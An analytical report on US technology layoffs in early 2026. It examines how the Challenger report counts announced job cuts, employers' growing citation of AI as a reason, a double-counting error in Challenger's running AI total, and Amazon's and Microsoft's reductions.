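# US technology layoffs in the first quarter of 2026 and the Challenger report for March

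## What the Challenger report counts and what it found in March 2026

US technology companies announced 52,050 job cuts in the first quarter of 2026, the highest first-quarter figure since 2023. The number comes from the Challenger report, a monthly count of job cuts announced by US-based employers. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes the report. In March 2026, employers across all industries cited artificial intelligence for more job cuts than any other reason, and it remained the most cited reason each month through at least July.

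People dispute what employers mean when they cite AI as a reason for layoffs. Some cuts may be replacement, where AI now does the eliminated employees' work. Others may be a budget shift, where a company moves money from salaries to AI spending, whether or not AI does the work. Critics also speak of "AI washing", or blaming AI for cuts with other causes, such as overhiring or weak sales. A single announcement can involve a mix of these.

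Financial markets treat the monthly release as important information, according to *Layoff Announcements* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser. The count has changed considerably since the spring. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) put the total for November 2026 at 75,321, up 71% from October. How reliable such figures are depends on how Challenger compiles them.

### How Challenger makes the count

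By its own account, Challenger was the first outplacement firm in the United States. James E. Challenger founded it in 1966, five years after he lost his job and found little support for people out of work. The firm still sells outplacement and career coaching. On its page *Outplacement For Companies*, it tells employers that supporting departing staff earns goodwill and keeps the remaining teams engaged. Challenger therefore sells to the kind of employers whose announcements it counts, and its monthly report brings it publicity. This does not mean the totals are wrong, but outsiders cannot easily check them because the published tables give sums by industry, state and reason, and Challenger names only a few of the announcements behind them.

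Challenger compiles its count from public information about layoffs, including data from state labor departments (CME Group, 2026), company filings and the news. For March 2026, it took a large reduction at the computer maker Dell from the company's annual filing. In July, it counted 12 nursing job cuts at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, after a nurses' union issued a press release about them.

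The Challenger report counts announced job cuts, which are positions that an employer says it will eliminate or has eliminated. Each month's total comes from a fairly small number of announcements. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) puts the number at nearly 450 for October 2025, with 153,074 cuts in total, and at roughly 350 for March 2025, with 275,240 cuts. The average announcement therefore covered about 340 jobs in October and nearly 800 in March, so a single big employer can substantially change the total for an industry or a state.

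Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *March 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) assigns each cut one industry, one state and one reason. The totals support this, since the figures by industry, by state and by reason each add up to exactly 60,620. The reason is the one the employer gave, and Challenger does not investigate whether it was the true cause. If a company closes a department to save money for AI, the cuts could plausibly be counted under closings, cost-cutting or AI, depending on how the company words its explanation.

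"Technology" is one of 30 industries in Challenger's tables. The category is narrower than the everyday term because Challenger counts FinTech, Electronics and Telecommunications separately. Those three industries together had 5,351 cuts in the first quarter of 2026, down from 7,186 a year earlier. Including them would raise the technology total for the quarter to 57,401 and lower its year-over-year increase from 40% to 30%.

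Challenger's location data are even less precise. Challenger assigns each cut to the location given in the announcement, which may be the layoff site or the corporate headquarters. The delivery company UPS, based in Georgia, announced 30,000 cuts in January 2026, and Georgia's total for that month was 31,415, compared with 267 a year earlier. Challenger evidently counted all the UPS cuts in Georgia, although the company has workers all over the country.

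The same practice leaves it unclear whether the count includes jobs abroad. Challenger's term, "U.S.-based employers", specifies where the employer is based but not where the job is. Its reports for January, February, March and July 2026 give no rule on foreign positions, and their tables assign every cut to a US state or the District of Columbia. If a multinational announces a worldwide figure and Challenger enters it at headquarters, jobs in India or Ireland would count as cuts in Texas or Washington, and readers could not subtract them. This matters most for technology, where large employers have staff in many countries.

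An announced cut also does not always mean that somebody loses a job. Challenger notes that some reductions consist of workers who accept early retirement or other offers to leave. CME Group adds that announced cuts can cover vacant or planned posts, and that the count does not separate layoffs from attrition, where a company leaves the posts of departing workers empty. *Challenger Layoffs Remained High* (Moeller, 2009), written during the financial crisis, pointed out that some planned cuts never happen, but still found the count informative. Over the previous ten years, the three-month average of announced cuts had an inverse correlation of 67% with the change in payroll employment, meaning that job growth tended to weaken when announcements rose.

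Timing also complicates the count. Employers sometimes announce a range, or a reduction spread over several years, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the announced figure, according to its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026). A three-year plan is therefore counted in one month. Cuts that employers later reverse may also remain in the total. The firm's *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025) lists 5,656 cases in which federal agencies had rescinded layoffs or tried to rehire people. Challenger entered these as hiring plans and did not subtract them from the job cuts.

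The count also leaves out jobs that companies eliminate in small batches without an announcement. It is not seasonally adjusted, and the first quarter usually has the most cuts. From 1989 to 2025, the first quarter averaged 207,756 cuts, compared with 176,025 in the third, so it is safer to compare a month with the same month in earlier years than with the month before. To estimate how many layoffs took place, economists use JOLTS, a monthly government survey of job openings, hires and separations.

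### The first quarter of 2026 in figures

The table brings together figures from Challenger's reports for January, February and March. A dash marks a figure that those reports do not contain.

| Announced job cuts | January 2026 | February 2026 | March 2026 | First quarter 2026 | First quarter 2025 | First quarter 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All industries | 108,435 | 48,307 | 60,620 | 217,362 | 497,052 | 270,416 |
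| Technology | 22,291 | 11,039 | 18,720 | 52,050 | 37,097 | 102,391 |
| Transportation | 31,243 | 459 | 539 | 32,241 | 4,017 | – |
| Health care | 17,107 | 2,121 | 4,292 | 23,520 | 11,840 | 22,950 |
| Retail | 3,193 | 3,255 | 2,446 | 8,894 | 57,084 | – |
| Government | 1,097 | 46 | 1,127 | 2,270 | 279,445 | – |
| All except government | 107,338 | 48,261 | 59,493 | 215,092 | 217,607 | – |

Press coverage on and after April 2 concentrated on technology and AI. Typical headlines were Bloomberg Government's *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026) and Search Engine Journal's *AI Leads All Reasons For U.S. Job Cuts In March, Report Says* (2026). Both are accurate, but they leave out the overall decline: employers as a whole announced fewer cuts in the quarter than in any first quarter since 2022, and 56% fewer than a year earlier.

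The first-quarter total fell mainly because a wave of federal layoffs in February and March 2025, driven by the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), was not repeated in 2026. Government accounts for 277,175 of the 279,690 fewer cuts. In March 2025 alone, government cuts reached 216,915, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for April attributes 99.9% of them to DOGE. Without government, the first-quarter total was about 1% lower than a year earlier. CME Group (2026) made the same comparison in its note on the March release, but misprinted 217,607, the total without government, as the government figure.

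"Lowest since 2022" means only that the first-quarter total of 217,362 job cuts was below those of 2023, 2024 and 2025. It was still about 5% above the long-run first-quarter average, and January's 108,435 cuts were the highest January figure since 2009.

Outside government, the total number of job cuts stayed level, but the cuts shifted between industries. Retailers announced 48,190 fewer cuts than in early 2025, a drop of 84%. Cuts rose in transportation, technology and health care, and the totals for transportation and health care were the highest Challenger has recorded for a first quarter.

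Transportation's record was due to UPS, which announced 30,000 job cuts, 93% of the industry's total for the quarter and 14% of the national total. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026) attributes the cuts to the end of UPS's ties with Amazon. Without them, transportation would have had 2,241 cuts, well below the 4,017 of a year earlier. The UPS plan is also the largest single cut that Challenger names in its reports for the quarter, and it is not included in the technology figures.

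Technology accounted for 31% of all cuts in March and 24% in the quarter. The industry's 52,050 cuts in the quarter were 40% more than in the first quarter of 2025 and about half the number in the same months of 2023, during a much larger round of layoffs. Nearly all of the 14,953 increase over 2025 came in January, when Amazon announced 16,000 cuts. January's total was up 14,803 from a year earlier, February's was down 3,515, and March's was up 3,665. Without Amazon's cuts, the quarter's total would have been 36,050, slightly less than a year earlier.

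That subtraction is a little unfair, since it removes the biggest announcement from only one of the two years. Still, it suggests that the 40% is weak evidence of an industry-wide acceleration. March's technology total is similarly concentrated, as Challenger attributes most of it to Dell.

Challenger also counts hiring plans. The technology industry announced plans to hire 250 people in the first quarter, down from 4,510 a year earlier. The technology figure probably leaves out a lot of hiring, because companies have less reason to publicize ordinary hiring than a large layoff. All employers together announced plans to hire 50,887 people, down 6%.

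### The reasons employers cited

Employers cited AI for 15,341 cuts in March, a quarter of the month's total, up from 7% in January and about 10% in February. Closings of stores, units or departments came second with 13,931, followed by restructuring with 8,726 and market and economic conditions with 6,597. AI led closings by only 1,410 jobs, so one mid-sized announcement could have reversed their order.

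Over the full quarter, however, market and economic conditions were the leading reason, with 45,103 cuts, followed by restructuring (37,916), closings (37,405) and contract loss (31,817). AI came fifth with 27,645 cuts, or 13% of the total, more than half of them in March. Almost all the contract-loss cuts (30,784) came in January, which fits the UPS announcement.

These categories mix different kinds of explanation. "Contract loss" and "market conditions" describe pressures on a business, while "closing" and "restructuring" describe management's response without identifying the pressure behind it. "AI" can refer to a cause, a plan or an expense. A ranking of these labels therefore shows fairly well how employers explained the cuts, but much less about why they made them.

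Challenger separates cuts attributed to AI from those attributed to other new technology, which it labels "Technological Update (automation)" or "Technological Update (possibly AI)". It uses the second label when a company gives new technology as the main reason for cuts and alludes to AI without directly linking the cuts to it. In the July report, Challenger filed cuts at the payments company Visa under AI. Visa had announced a 7% reduction as part of an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work. Montefiore eliminated the 12 nursing jobs after adopting software from a company called Datavant. The union described this as replacement by AI, and hospital leaders called that description misleading. Challenger labeled these cuts "possibly AI" because the hospital had not made clear which product it was using.

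The Visa case shows that a job cut can be counted under AI before any AI system has taken over a task, because the company's statement was about how AI would reshape work in the future.

The boundary between Challenger's categories affects comparisons between years. In 2025 Challenger attributed 54,836 cuts to AI and another 20,219 to "possibly AI", for a total of 75,055. In the first quarter of 2026 it attributed none to "possibly AI" and 1,353 to automation, all in February. Part of the growth in the AI category may therefore come from employers naming AI in 2026 after only hinting at it in 2025. By July Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, had noticed companies moving from hedged language to open talk of AI.

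The published tables give reasons for job cuts only for all industries together, so the two findings from March do not show that AI caused the technology cuts. The tables only set limits on the share of technology cuts attributed to AI. If every cut attributed to AI had been at a technology company, AI would have been the cited reason for 82% of technology's cuts in March and 53% in the quarter. At the other extreme, all 15,341 cuts attributed to AI in March could have been among the 41,900 outside technology, so the tables are also consistent with a share of zero for that month.

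The true share for the quarter must be below 53%, because some AI cuts were outside technology. Chemical manufacturers announced 4,701 cuts in January, most of them at Dow, which cited a shift to AI and automation. Challenger's April report named AI as the main reason for chemical cuts that year. Dow therefore probably accounted for much of January's 7,624 AI cuts, in the month when technology cuts were at their highest for the quarter. Amazon's 16,000 cuts cannot have been among them, because they were more than twice January's AI total.

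### Two totals for AI since 2023

Challenger has tracked AI as a separate reason for job cuts since 2023, and it published two different running totals for March 2026. The PDF lists 107,094 cuts attributed to AI, or 3.7% of all cuts announced since 2023. The web version, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), lists 99,470, or 3.5%.

The lower figure is correct. Employers cited AI for 4,247 cuts in 2023, 12,742 in 2024 and 54,836 in 2025, which add up to the total of 71,825 in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). Adding the 27,645 cuts from the first quarter of 2026 gives 99,470.

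The two published totals differ by 7,624, exactly the number of AI cuts in January 2026. This suggests that January's cuts were counted twice, and where the double count began can be found from the monthly reports.

| Month | AI cuts in the month | Running total, recalculated | Running total as published |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| December 2025 | – | 71,825 | 71,825 |
| January 2026 | 7,624 | 79,449 | 79,449 |
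| February 2026 | 4,680 | 84,129 | 91,753 |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 99,470 | 107,094 (PDF); 99,470 (web) |

The running total was correct through January, but Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February; Hiring Plans Down 56% YTD* (2026) introduced an error. February's 4,680 cuts should have been added to the previous running total of 79,449. The published total of 91,753 instead equals 79,449 plus 12,304, the year-to-date figure, which already included January's cuts. The error was hard to spot from the percentages because the correct and incorrect totals both round to 3% of all cuts since 2023. The March PDF carried the error forward by adding 15,341 to 91,753, for a total of 107,094.

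The monthly and quarterly AI figures are unaffected. Challenger's later numbers also follow the lower series. The July report gives 184,538 cuts since 2023, the sum of 71,825 through the end of 2025 and 112,713 from January to July 2026.

Both versions for March are still loosely worded. Challenger writes that employers cited AI in a certain number of "job cut announcements", and Search Engine Journal repeated the phrase with the figure of 99,470. That figure is the number of job cuts, not announcements. A typical month has a few hundred announcements, so far fewer than 99,470 employers must have been behind the cuts.

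## Technology layoffs from 2023 to 2025

Technology companies announced 102,391 job cuts in the first quarter of 2023, during the industry's largest round of layoffs since the dot-com crash of 2001. That makes 2023 an unusually high baseline for comparison. Challenger first listed AI as a reason for job cuts in May 2023, after that quarter had ended.

### Why technology companies cut jobs in 2022 and 2023

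The layoffs began suddenly in mid-2022. Technology companies announced only 267 job cuts in the first quarter of that year, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Rise 15% in March 2023* (2023), but 97,171 in the whole year, nearly all of them after May. They announced another 136,831 in the first five months of 2023, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2023 Layoffs Jump on Tech, Retail, Auto* (2023). Announced cuts therefore totaled about 229,500 in the twelve months from June 2022 to May 2023, compared with the calendar-year record at the time of 168,395, set in 2001.

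Roger Lee, a startup founder, keeps a separate tally of technology layoffs on his website Layoffs.fyi. By early July 2023 he had counted 212,294 that year, already more than the 164,709 in all of 2022, as Thorbecke reported in *AI is already linked to layoffs in the industry that created it*.

Pandemic growth led to layoffs at Meta, the owner of Facebook. In November 2022 the company announced more than 11,000 cuts, about 13% of its workforce and the first broad reduction in its history. It had more than 87,000 employees at the end of that September, according to PetaPixel's *Zuckerberg Apologizes as Meta Sends Email at Dawn Laying off 11,000 Staff* (2022). In a letter reproduced in Dice's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Explains Why He Cut 11,000 Workers* (2022), the chief executive told staff that he had expected the pandemic's online boom to last and had greatly increased investment. Online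 commerce then fell back to its earlier trend and the economy weakened. In March 2023 Zuckerberg announced another 10,000 cuts, bringing the total to about a quarter of the September 2022 workforce.

Investors had also turned against the industry. Technology shares boomed during the pandemic, according to DW's *Meta cuts 11,000 jobs, Mark Zuckerberg apologizes to staff* (2022). But The Drum's *Zuckerberg says he 'got this wrong' as Meta lays off 11,000 employees* (2022) reports that Meta's shares had fallen by around 70% by the end of September 2022, and lists high interest rates, inflation and changes in the advertising market among the company's troubles. Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive and tend to lower the share prices of companies, including many in technology, whose expected profits lie far in the future.

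Other large firms cut jobs partly for reasons other than pandemic overhiring. Microsoft announced 10,000 layoffs in January 2023 as part of broader cost-cutting. The same month, IBM announced about 3,900 layoffs, or 1.5% of its global workforce, along with an upbeat sales forecast. Ford (2023) reported that IBM's cuts would focus on workers who remained after it spun off Kyndryl and Watson Health.

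The explanation is still a good one for the industry as a whole. Zuckerberg's account is more credible than most corporate explanations because he blamed his own forecast. As layoffs rose, technology companies' announced hiring plans fell from 28,701 people in the first quarter of 2022 to 9,323 a year later. Across all industries, employers cited market and economic conditions for 167,575 cuts in the first quarter of 2023, or 62% of the total. Andy Challenger pointed to rising interest rates and companies' efforts to control costs.

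AI spending was already part of these plans. In November 2022 Zuckerberg said Meta would move resources to a few growth areas, including its AI systems for recommending content, and in his March 2023 letter he outlined heavy investment in AI. Microsoft confirmed a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI days after announcing its layoffs. Challenger did not yet have an AI category, so it could not have counted any of these cuts under AI. It might have counted some of them that way if the companies had made similar announcements in 2026.

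### First-quarter totals from 2022 to 2026

The table shows the job cuts technology companies announced and their first-quarter hiring plans, both from Challenger's reports. The April to December column is the full-year total minus the first-quarter total.

| Year | Cuts, first quarter | Cuts, April to December | Cuts, full year | Hiring plans, first quarter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 267 | 96,904 | 97,171 | 28,701 |
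| 2023 | 102,391 | 65,641 | 168,032 | 9,323 |
| 2024 | 42,442 | 91,546 | 133,988 | 2,237 |
| 2025 | 37,097 | 117,348 | 154,445 | 4,510 |
| 2026 | 52,050 | – | – | 250 |

The figure for early 2024 comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Jump in March 2024 to Highest Total Since January 2023* (2024). It matches the sum of the three monthly totals, and the firm's *Federal Cuts Dominate March 2025 Total* (2025) repeats it.

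The 52,050 technology job cuts in the first quarter of 2026 were the highest first-quarter total since 2023. They were 23% above the 2024 figure but only 51% of the 2023 figure.

Those two quarters were mild only by comparison, and cuts over both full years were high. Technology cuts exceeded 130,000 in each year from 2023 to 2025, a level they had previously passed only in 2001 and 2002. The 2024 total was slightly above the 131,294 cuts of 2002, and the 2023 total was 363 below the 2001 record.

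Technology companies also shifted their cuts to later in the year. They announced 61% of their cuts in the first quarter in 2023, compared with 32% in 2024 and 24% in 2025. Cuts from April to December rose each year, from 65,641 to 91,546 to 117,348. Comparing only first quarters misses this increase. Technology companies announced 46,567 cuts in the last quarter of 2025 and 12% more in the first quarter of 2026, a small rise given that employers usually announce more cuts at the start of the year.

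In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026), Andy Challenger attributed the 2025 cuts to the industry's rapid move into AI combined with "over-hiring over the last decade". Overhiring becomes a weaker explanation as time passes, because technology companies announced more than 550,000 cuts from 2022 through 2025, which should have undone much of the pandemic's excess. However, they may have hired again during those years, and the firm's figures do not show how much.

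### AI as a cited reason from May 2023

Bloomberg Law's *Job Cuts From AI Are Just Beginning, Challenger Report Suggests* (2023) reported a new entry, "Artificial Intelligence," in Challenger's long-running table of reasons for job cuts for May 2023. Challenger added it when employers began to cite AI, which they did for about 3,900 cuts that month, all in technology. These made up 5% of all cuts and 17% of technology cuts, and AI was the seventh most cited reason, according to Snider (2023). Andy Challenger said the firm was surprised at how soon employers had cited AI, as Shin (2023) reported in *The A.I. job culling has already begun*.

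From the start, the category covered more than jobs replaced by AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Announced By US-Based Companies Surge 136% to 82,307* (2024) defines it as cuts companies made because they were "pivoting to developing" AI or because AI had replaced tasks and roles. It would therefore include both a company that dismissed salespeople to hire AI engineers and one that replaced its salespeople with AI software.

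The best-known early cases mostly involved a change of direction:

- Dropbox, a file-storage company, cut about 500 jobs in late April 2023, or 16% of its workforce. Its chief executive, Drew Houston, wrote that its next stage of growth required different skills, particularly in AI. The company was still hiring for AI roles that summer.
- Chegg, which sells homework help, cut about 80 jobs in June 2023, or 4% of its workforce. It told regulators that the cuts would help it carry out its AI strategy.
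- Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, cut staff after AI products had directly undercut its business. Constantz (2024), in *Over 4,000 workers have lost their jobs to AI since May*, described Chegg's situation the same way.

AI reduced demand for what Chegg and Stack Overflow sold, so they needed fewer people even if no AI system took over work inside either company. Their layoffs therefore don't fit neatly under replacement or a budget shift.

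None of these cases accounts for the 3,900 cuts in May. Dropbox announced its layoffs too early, Chegg announced its very small cut too late, and Challenger did not name the companies involved. IBM's cuts in January were the same size but are unrelated. About 92% of the 4,247 cuts for which employers cited AI in 2023 came in May, so the first yearly figure in the series depends almost entirely on one month's cuts by unidentified employers.

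The total was small partly because employers avoided discussing AI's role in job cuts. In May 2023, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company expected to pause hiring for roles that AI could replace. Johnny Taylor, the head of the Society for Human Resource Management, told Constantz that IBM "got beaten up pretty bad" for its openness and that other companies had decided to act quietly. In early 2024, UPS chief executive Carol Tomé said new technologies, including AI, had helped make large layoffs possible, but a spokesperson later said AI was not replacing workers. Andy Challenger told Constantz that his firm was "certainly undercounting" jobs lost to AI.

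Some effects of AI also don't appear in counts of job cuts. The Swedish payments company Klarna stopped hiring in December 2023 because, its chief executive said, AI tools let fewer people do the same work. A hiring freeze reduces employment over time without any announced job cuts. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, stopped working with about 10% of its contractors in January 2024 and attributed the decision partly to AI. It said no full-time employees were affected and denied that it was directly replacing workers with AI.

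Employers that announced cuts often gave a reason other than AI. In January and February 2024, they cited "technological update" for 15,225 cuts and AI for only 383, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Jump in February 2024* (2024). The 15,225 cuts were almost as many as the 15,489 Challenger had tracked under "technological update" since 2007. Andy Challenger thought companies were using the term to avoid the backlash of naming AI, although he noted that they were also introducing robots and other automation.

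This wording may make the growth of AI as a cited reason look steeper than it was. The AI category alone was 4.3 times as large in 2025 as in 2024. Adding the technological updates of early 2024 to the first year, and the "possibly AI" cuts to the second, gives totals of 27,967 and 75,055. The 2025 total is then at most 2.7 times the 2024 total, because any technological updates later in 2024 would lower the ratio. This broader measure is only a rough check because it includes some automation unrelated to AI, but cuts linked to new technology clearly rose.

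The next table shows when they rose. The figure for January to September 2025 is Challenger's total through October minus October itself.

| Period | Cuts citing AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 (AI listed from May) | 4,247 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 12,742 | 1.7% |
| January to September 2025 | 17,375 | 1.8% |
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 20.3% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 8.8% |
| December 2025 | 142 | 0.4% |
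| 2025 in full | 54,836 | 4.5% |

Through September 2025, AI's share of all job cuts was almost the same as in 2024. The federal layoffs of early 2025 lowered this share, but it would still be only 2.7% without the cuts that Challenger attributes to DOGE. The pace of AI-attributed cuts had started to increase over the summer. Fortune (2025) reported just over 10,000 for the first seven months, which leaves about 7,000 for August and September.

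Fortune also wrote that AI had caused more than 27,000 technology job losses since 2023. Challenger's figures show about that many for all industries combined, so Fortune's figure is correct only if no company in any other industry cited AI for job cuts.

### October 2025

In October 2025 employers announced 153,074 job cuts, nearly three times as many as in September. The number of separate announcements rose much less, from just under 400 to nearly 450, so most of the increase came from larger layoffs. The average announcement grew from about 140 jobs to about 340.

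Warehousing and technology companies announced more than half of the job cuts in October 2025. Warehousing cuts rose to 47,878 from 984 in September, and technology cuts rose to 33,281 from 5,639. The month included large corporate layoffs at Amazon. Employers cited AI for 31,039 of October's cuts, or 57% of all cuts attributed to AI in 2025. Without October, the 2025 total for AI would have been 23,797, slightly less than double the 2024 total.

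AI was the second most cited reason, after cost-cutting, which employers cited for 50,437 cuts. The technology cuts and the AI cuts were not necessarily the same jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025) also mentions automation in warehousing, which could account for some of the AI cuts.

Employers announced more job cuts in October 2025 than in any October since 2003, when they announced 171,874. Andy Challenger said, "Like in 2003, a disruptive technology is changing the landscape." In 2003 that technology was the cell phone, whose spread coincided with large layoffs in telecommunications.

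The parallel is loose. Challenger's account of October 2003 also includes large retail layoffs that followed acquisitions and were unrelated to phones. For 2025, Andy Challenger named several causes besides AI, including weaker spending, rising costs and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom. He compares two months of heavy layoffs in which a new technology was spreading, but does not estimate how many jobs the technology eliminated in either month.

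The timing was also unusual. October job cuts averaged 47,086 from 2014 to 2024, because many employers had stopped announcing layoffs shortly before the holidays. Andy Challenger attributed the change to social media, where dismissed workers could publicly describe how they were treated. In October 2025, large employers announced layoffs anyway, and many openly cited AI, which companies had been reluctant to do in early 2024.

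Technology cuts fell after the October surge, to 12,377 in November and 909 in December. Employers across the whole economy cited AI for just 142 cuts in December. Cuts attributed to AI rose again in January 2026 and reached 15,341 in March, about half of October's number. AI was still the top reason cited in March because no other reason came close to cost-cutting's October total.

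## Amazon, Microsoft and the Seattle region

Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and about 16,000 in January 2026. The January round equals 72% of the 22,291 technology cuts that Challenger counted that month and 31% of the 52,050 technology cuts it counted in the quarter. Challenger cannot have counted the round under retail, because its retail total for January was only 3,193.

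Microsoft made its large staff reductions outside the quarter. It laid off more than 15,000 people in 2025 and offered voluntary retirement to part of its US staff in spring 2026. Amazon has its headquarters in Seattle and Microsoft in nearby Redmond. Challenger lists 22,028 cuts for Washington state in the first quarter of 2026, but local records show far fewer.

### Amazon's cuts from October 2025 to December 2026

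Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, announced both large rounds in memos to staff. The figure of 14,000 in the October memo, which Amazon published, refers to roles rather than people. Amazon gave most employees whose roles it cut 90 days to look for another job inside the company. Those who found none, or did not want one, could get severance pay, outplacement services and health benefits. Fewer than 14,000 people therefore probably left.

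The January round completed the same reorganization. Amazon (2026) explained that many teams had settled their changes in October, while others had needed until January. According to GeekWire, news reports in October had put the eventual total at as many as 30,000 people. The two rounds add up to that number, which would be the largest reduction in Amazon's history, ahead of the 27,000 corporate jobs it cut in stages in 2023. The 16,000 cuts behind Challenger's high first-quarter figure therefore came largely from a reorganization begun the year before, so they are weak evidence that something new happened in 2026.

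Amazon's severance costs do not show whether it had decided the size of the January round in advance. GeekWire reports a $1.8 billion charge in the third quarter of 2025, which is about $129,000 for each of 14,000 roles or $60,000 for each of 30,000. Either amount is plausible for well-paid office staff.

In January Galetti also addressed the fear that Amazon would now announce broad cuts every few months. "That's not our plan," she wrote, although she added that every team would keep making adjustments. Smaller rounds followed from the summer on:

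- In July Amazon confirmed cuts in the unit that builds its large AI models but did not disclose how many, as Millward (2026), in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, reported.
- In August 121 workers in Washington state lost their jobs, in both corporate offices and warehouses. At one building in Bellevue, the 49 cuts ranged from entry-level software engineers to a vice president of legal, according to Schlosser (2026), in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs*.
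- In early October, during one of its big sales events, Amazon cut jobs in customer service, support for sellers and retail engineering. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*, describes the teams. The round covered fewer than 1,000 white-collar jobs in the United States, India and the United Kingdom, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*.
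- In late October about 250 jobs went in devices and services, shortly after Amazon launched new Kindle e-readers and tablets. Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026) mentions this round in its report on the next one.
- On December 1, during the annual conference of its cloud business, Amazon cut jobs in books, Kindle, human resources and Amazon Business, which sells to companies.

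Estimates of the December round differ but are compatible. Human Resources Director relays a Reuters source who put it at fewer than 1,000 workers, while EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) also cites an account of a few hundred. James's *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (2026) reports that about 300 of the jobs were in the stores team. Amazon spoke only of a "relatively small number of roles", as KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026) reported.

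The later rounds were small compared with the first two. The four with known sizes add up to fewer than 2,400 jobs, about 15% of the January round, even if the early October and December rounds each came close to 1,000. Amazon has not announced another of the broad reductions Galetti wrote about, but its employees have faced new cuts every month or two since July.

Adding state filings to company announcements can also count small rounds of layoffs twice. In early November, a state filing disclosed 95 Amazon cuts in Washington, with departure dates from December 7 to January 25. Bishop (2026) reported in *Filing* that these were part of the retail layoffs Amazon had already announced, not a new round.

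### How Amazon explained the cuts

In June 2025, before either large round of layoffs, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to employees that AI would change how they worked and reduce the total corporate workforce in the next few years (Fortune, 2025). He expected Amazon to need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other kinds of work, but thought the eventual outcome was hard to predict.

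In her October 2025 memo, Galetti gave mostly organizational reasons: less bureaucracy, fewer layers of management, and more "ownership", Amazon's word for employees taking responsibility for their own decisions. To explain why a company that was doing well should cut jobs, she wrote that AI was letting companies innovate much faster than before and that Amazon had to be leaner to keep up. She did not claim that AI had taken over the work of the people leaving. She also mentioned shifting resources to Amazon's "biggest bets", which sounds like a budget shift, but she did not name them.

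A few days later, on an October 30 earnings call, Jassy said the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least". He attributed them to culture. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) quotes his explanation that a company growing as fast as Amazon had ends up with many more people and layers. He argued that extra layers weaken the ownership of the employees who do the actual work and should be making quick, reversible decisions themselves.

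Amazon's corporate headcount did grow as he described, tripling between 2017 and 2022, according to figures that GeekWire takes from The Information, a technology news site. Weak sales are an unlikely cause of the layoffs, because Amazon's revenue in the quarter was 13% higher than a year earlier. Axios also described a lasting "hiring hangover" in technology and ranked AI lower among the causes.

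Culture may not have been the only motive, however. Removing managers also saves their salaries, and Amazon was heading for about $220 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. Jassy also allowed that AI could become a reason later when he said "not right now, at least."

Amazon no longer cited AI when it explained its January 2026 layoffs. Galetti repeated that the company wanted fewer layers, more ownership and less bureaucracy, and came closest to mentioning AI when she said the world was changing faster than ever. When Amazon cut jobs in its AI unit in July, it told Millward that it was sharpening its focus on the projects that mattered most to customers. In December, spokesperson Brad Glasser said the new structure would help teams deliver on their priorities. EconoTimes notes that Amazon has not said AI directly caused the December cuts.

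On a podcast in October 2026, Jassy was more specific about what AI could do. He said that six engineers had rebuilt the core of Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, in 76 days, and that the same work would once have taken 40 people a year (Huxiu, *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈*, 2026, a Chinese transcript of the interview). By those numbers, the project took about 3% of the labor previously needed. He also expected the number of people in traditional jobs at large companies to keep falling.

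The Bedrock project is the clearest example Jassy has given of AI reducing the need for staff. But it is a single software engineering project, picked by the head of a company that sells AI services. It offers little evidence of AI's effect on staffing in customer service, human resources or devices, where Amazon made many of its later cuts.

Amazon has cited AI mostly in forecasts and general remarks, and has given organizational reasons for specific job cuts. Challenger therefore did not attribute Amazon's January layoffs to AI.

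It is less clear whether Challenger attributed Amazon's 14,000 cuts in October 2025 to AI, restructuring or cost-cutting. The memo gave several reasons, and the chief executive corrected its emphasis on AI within days. If Challenger took AI to be the main reason, Amazon accounted for 45% of the 31,039 cuts it attributed to AI that month. The highest monthly AI total of 2025 may therefore have depended on how Challenger read one memo.

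### Microsoft's layoffs and retirement offer

Microsoft laid off more than 15,000 employees in 2025, according to *From coder to shuttle driver* (Nickelsburg, 2026). That was more than 50% above the 10,000 layoffs it announced in January 2023, and about a tenth of the technology cuts Challenger counted in 2025.

In spring 2026 the company turned to a gentler method and offered voluntary retirement to about 7% of its US staff. Such an offer lets a company shrink without choosing whom to dismiss. It also makes the reduction harder to count, because nobody knows at the announcement how many people will accept.

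Challenger attributed 9,295 job cuts in April 2026 to voluntary severance, and Microsoft's offer could account for most of them. Microsoft had about 125,000 US employees in mid-2025, so the 7% who were eligible would be about 8,750 people, or 94% of Challenger's figure. This suggests that Challenger counted everyone who was eligible, consistent with its practice of recording the number an employer announces.

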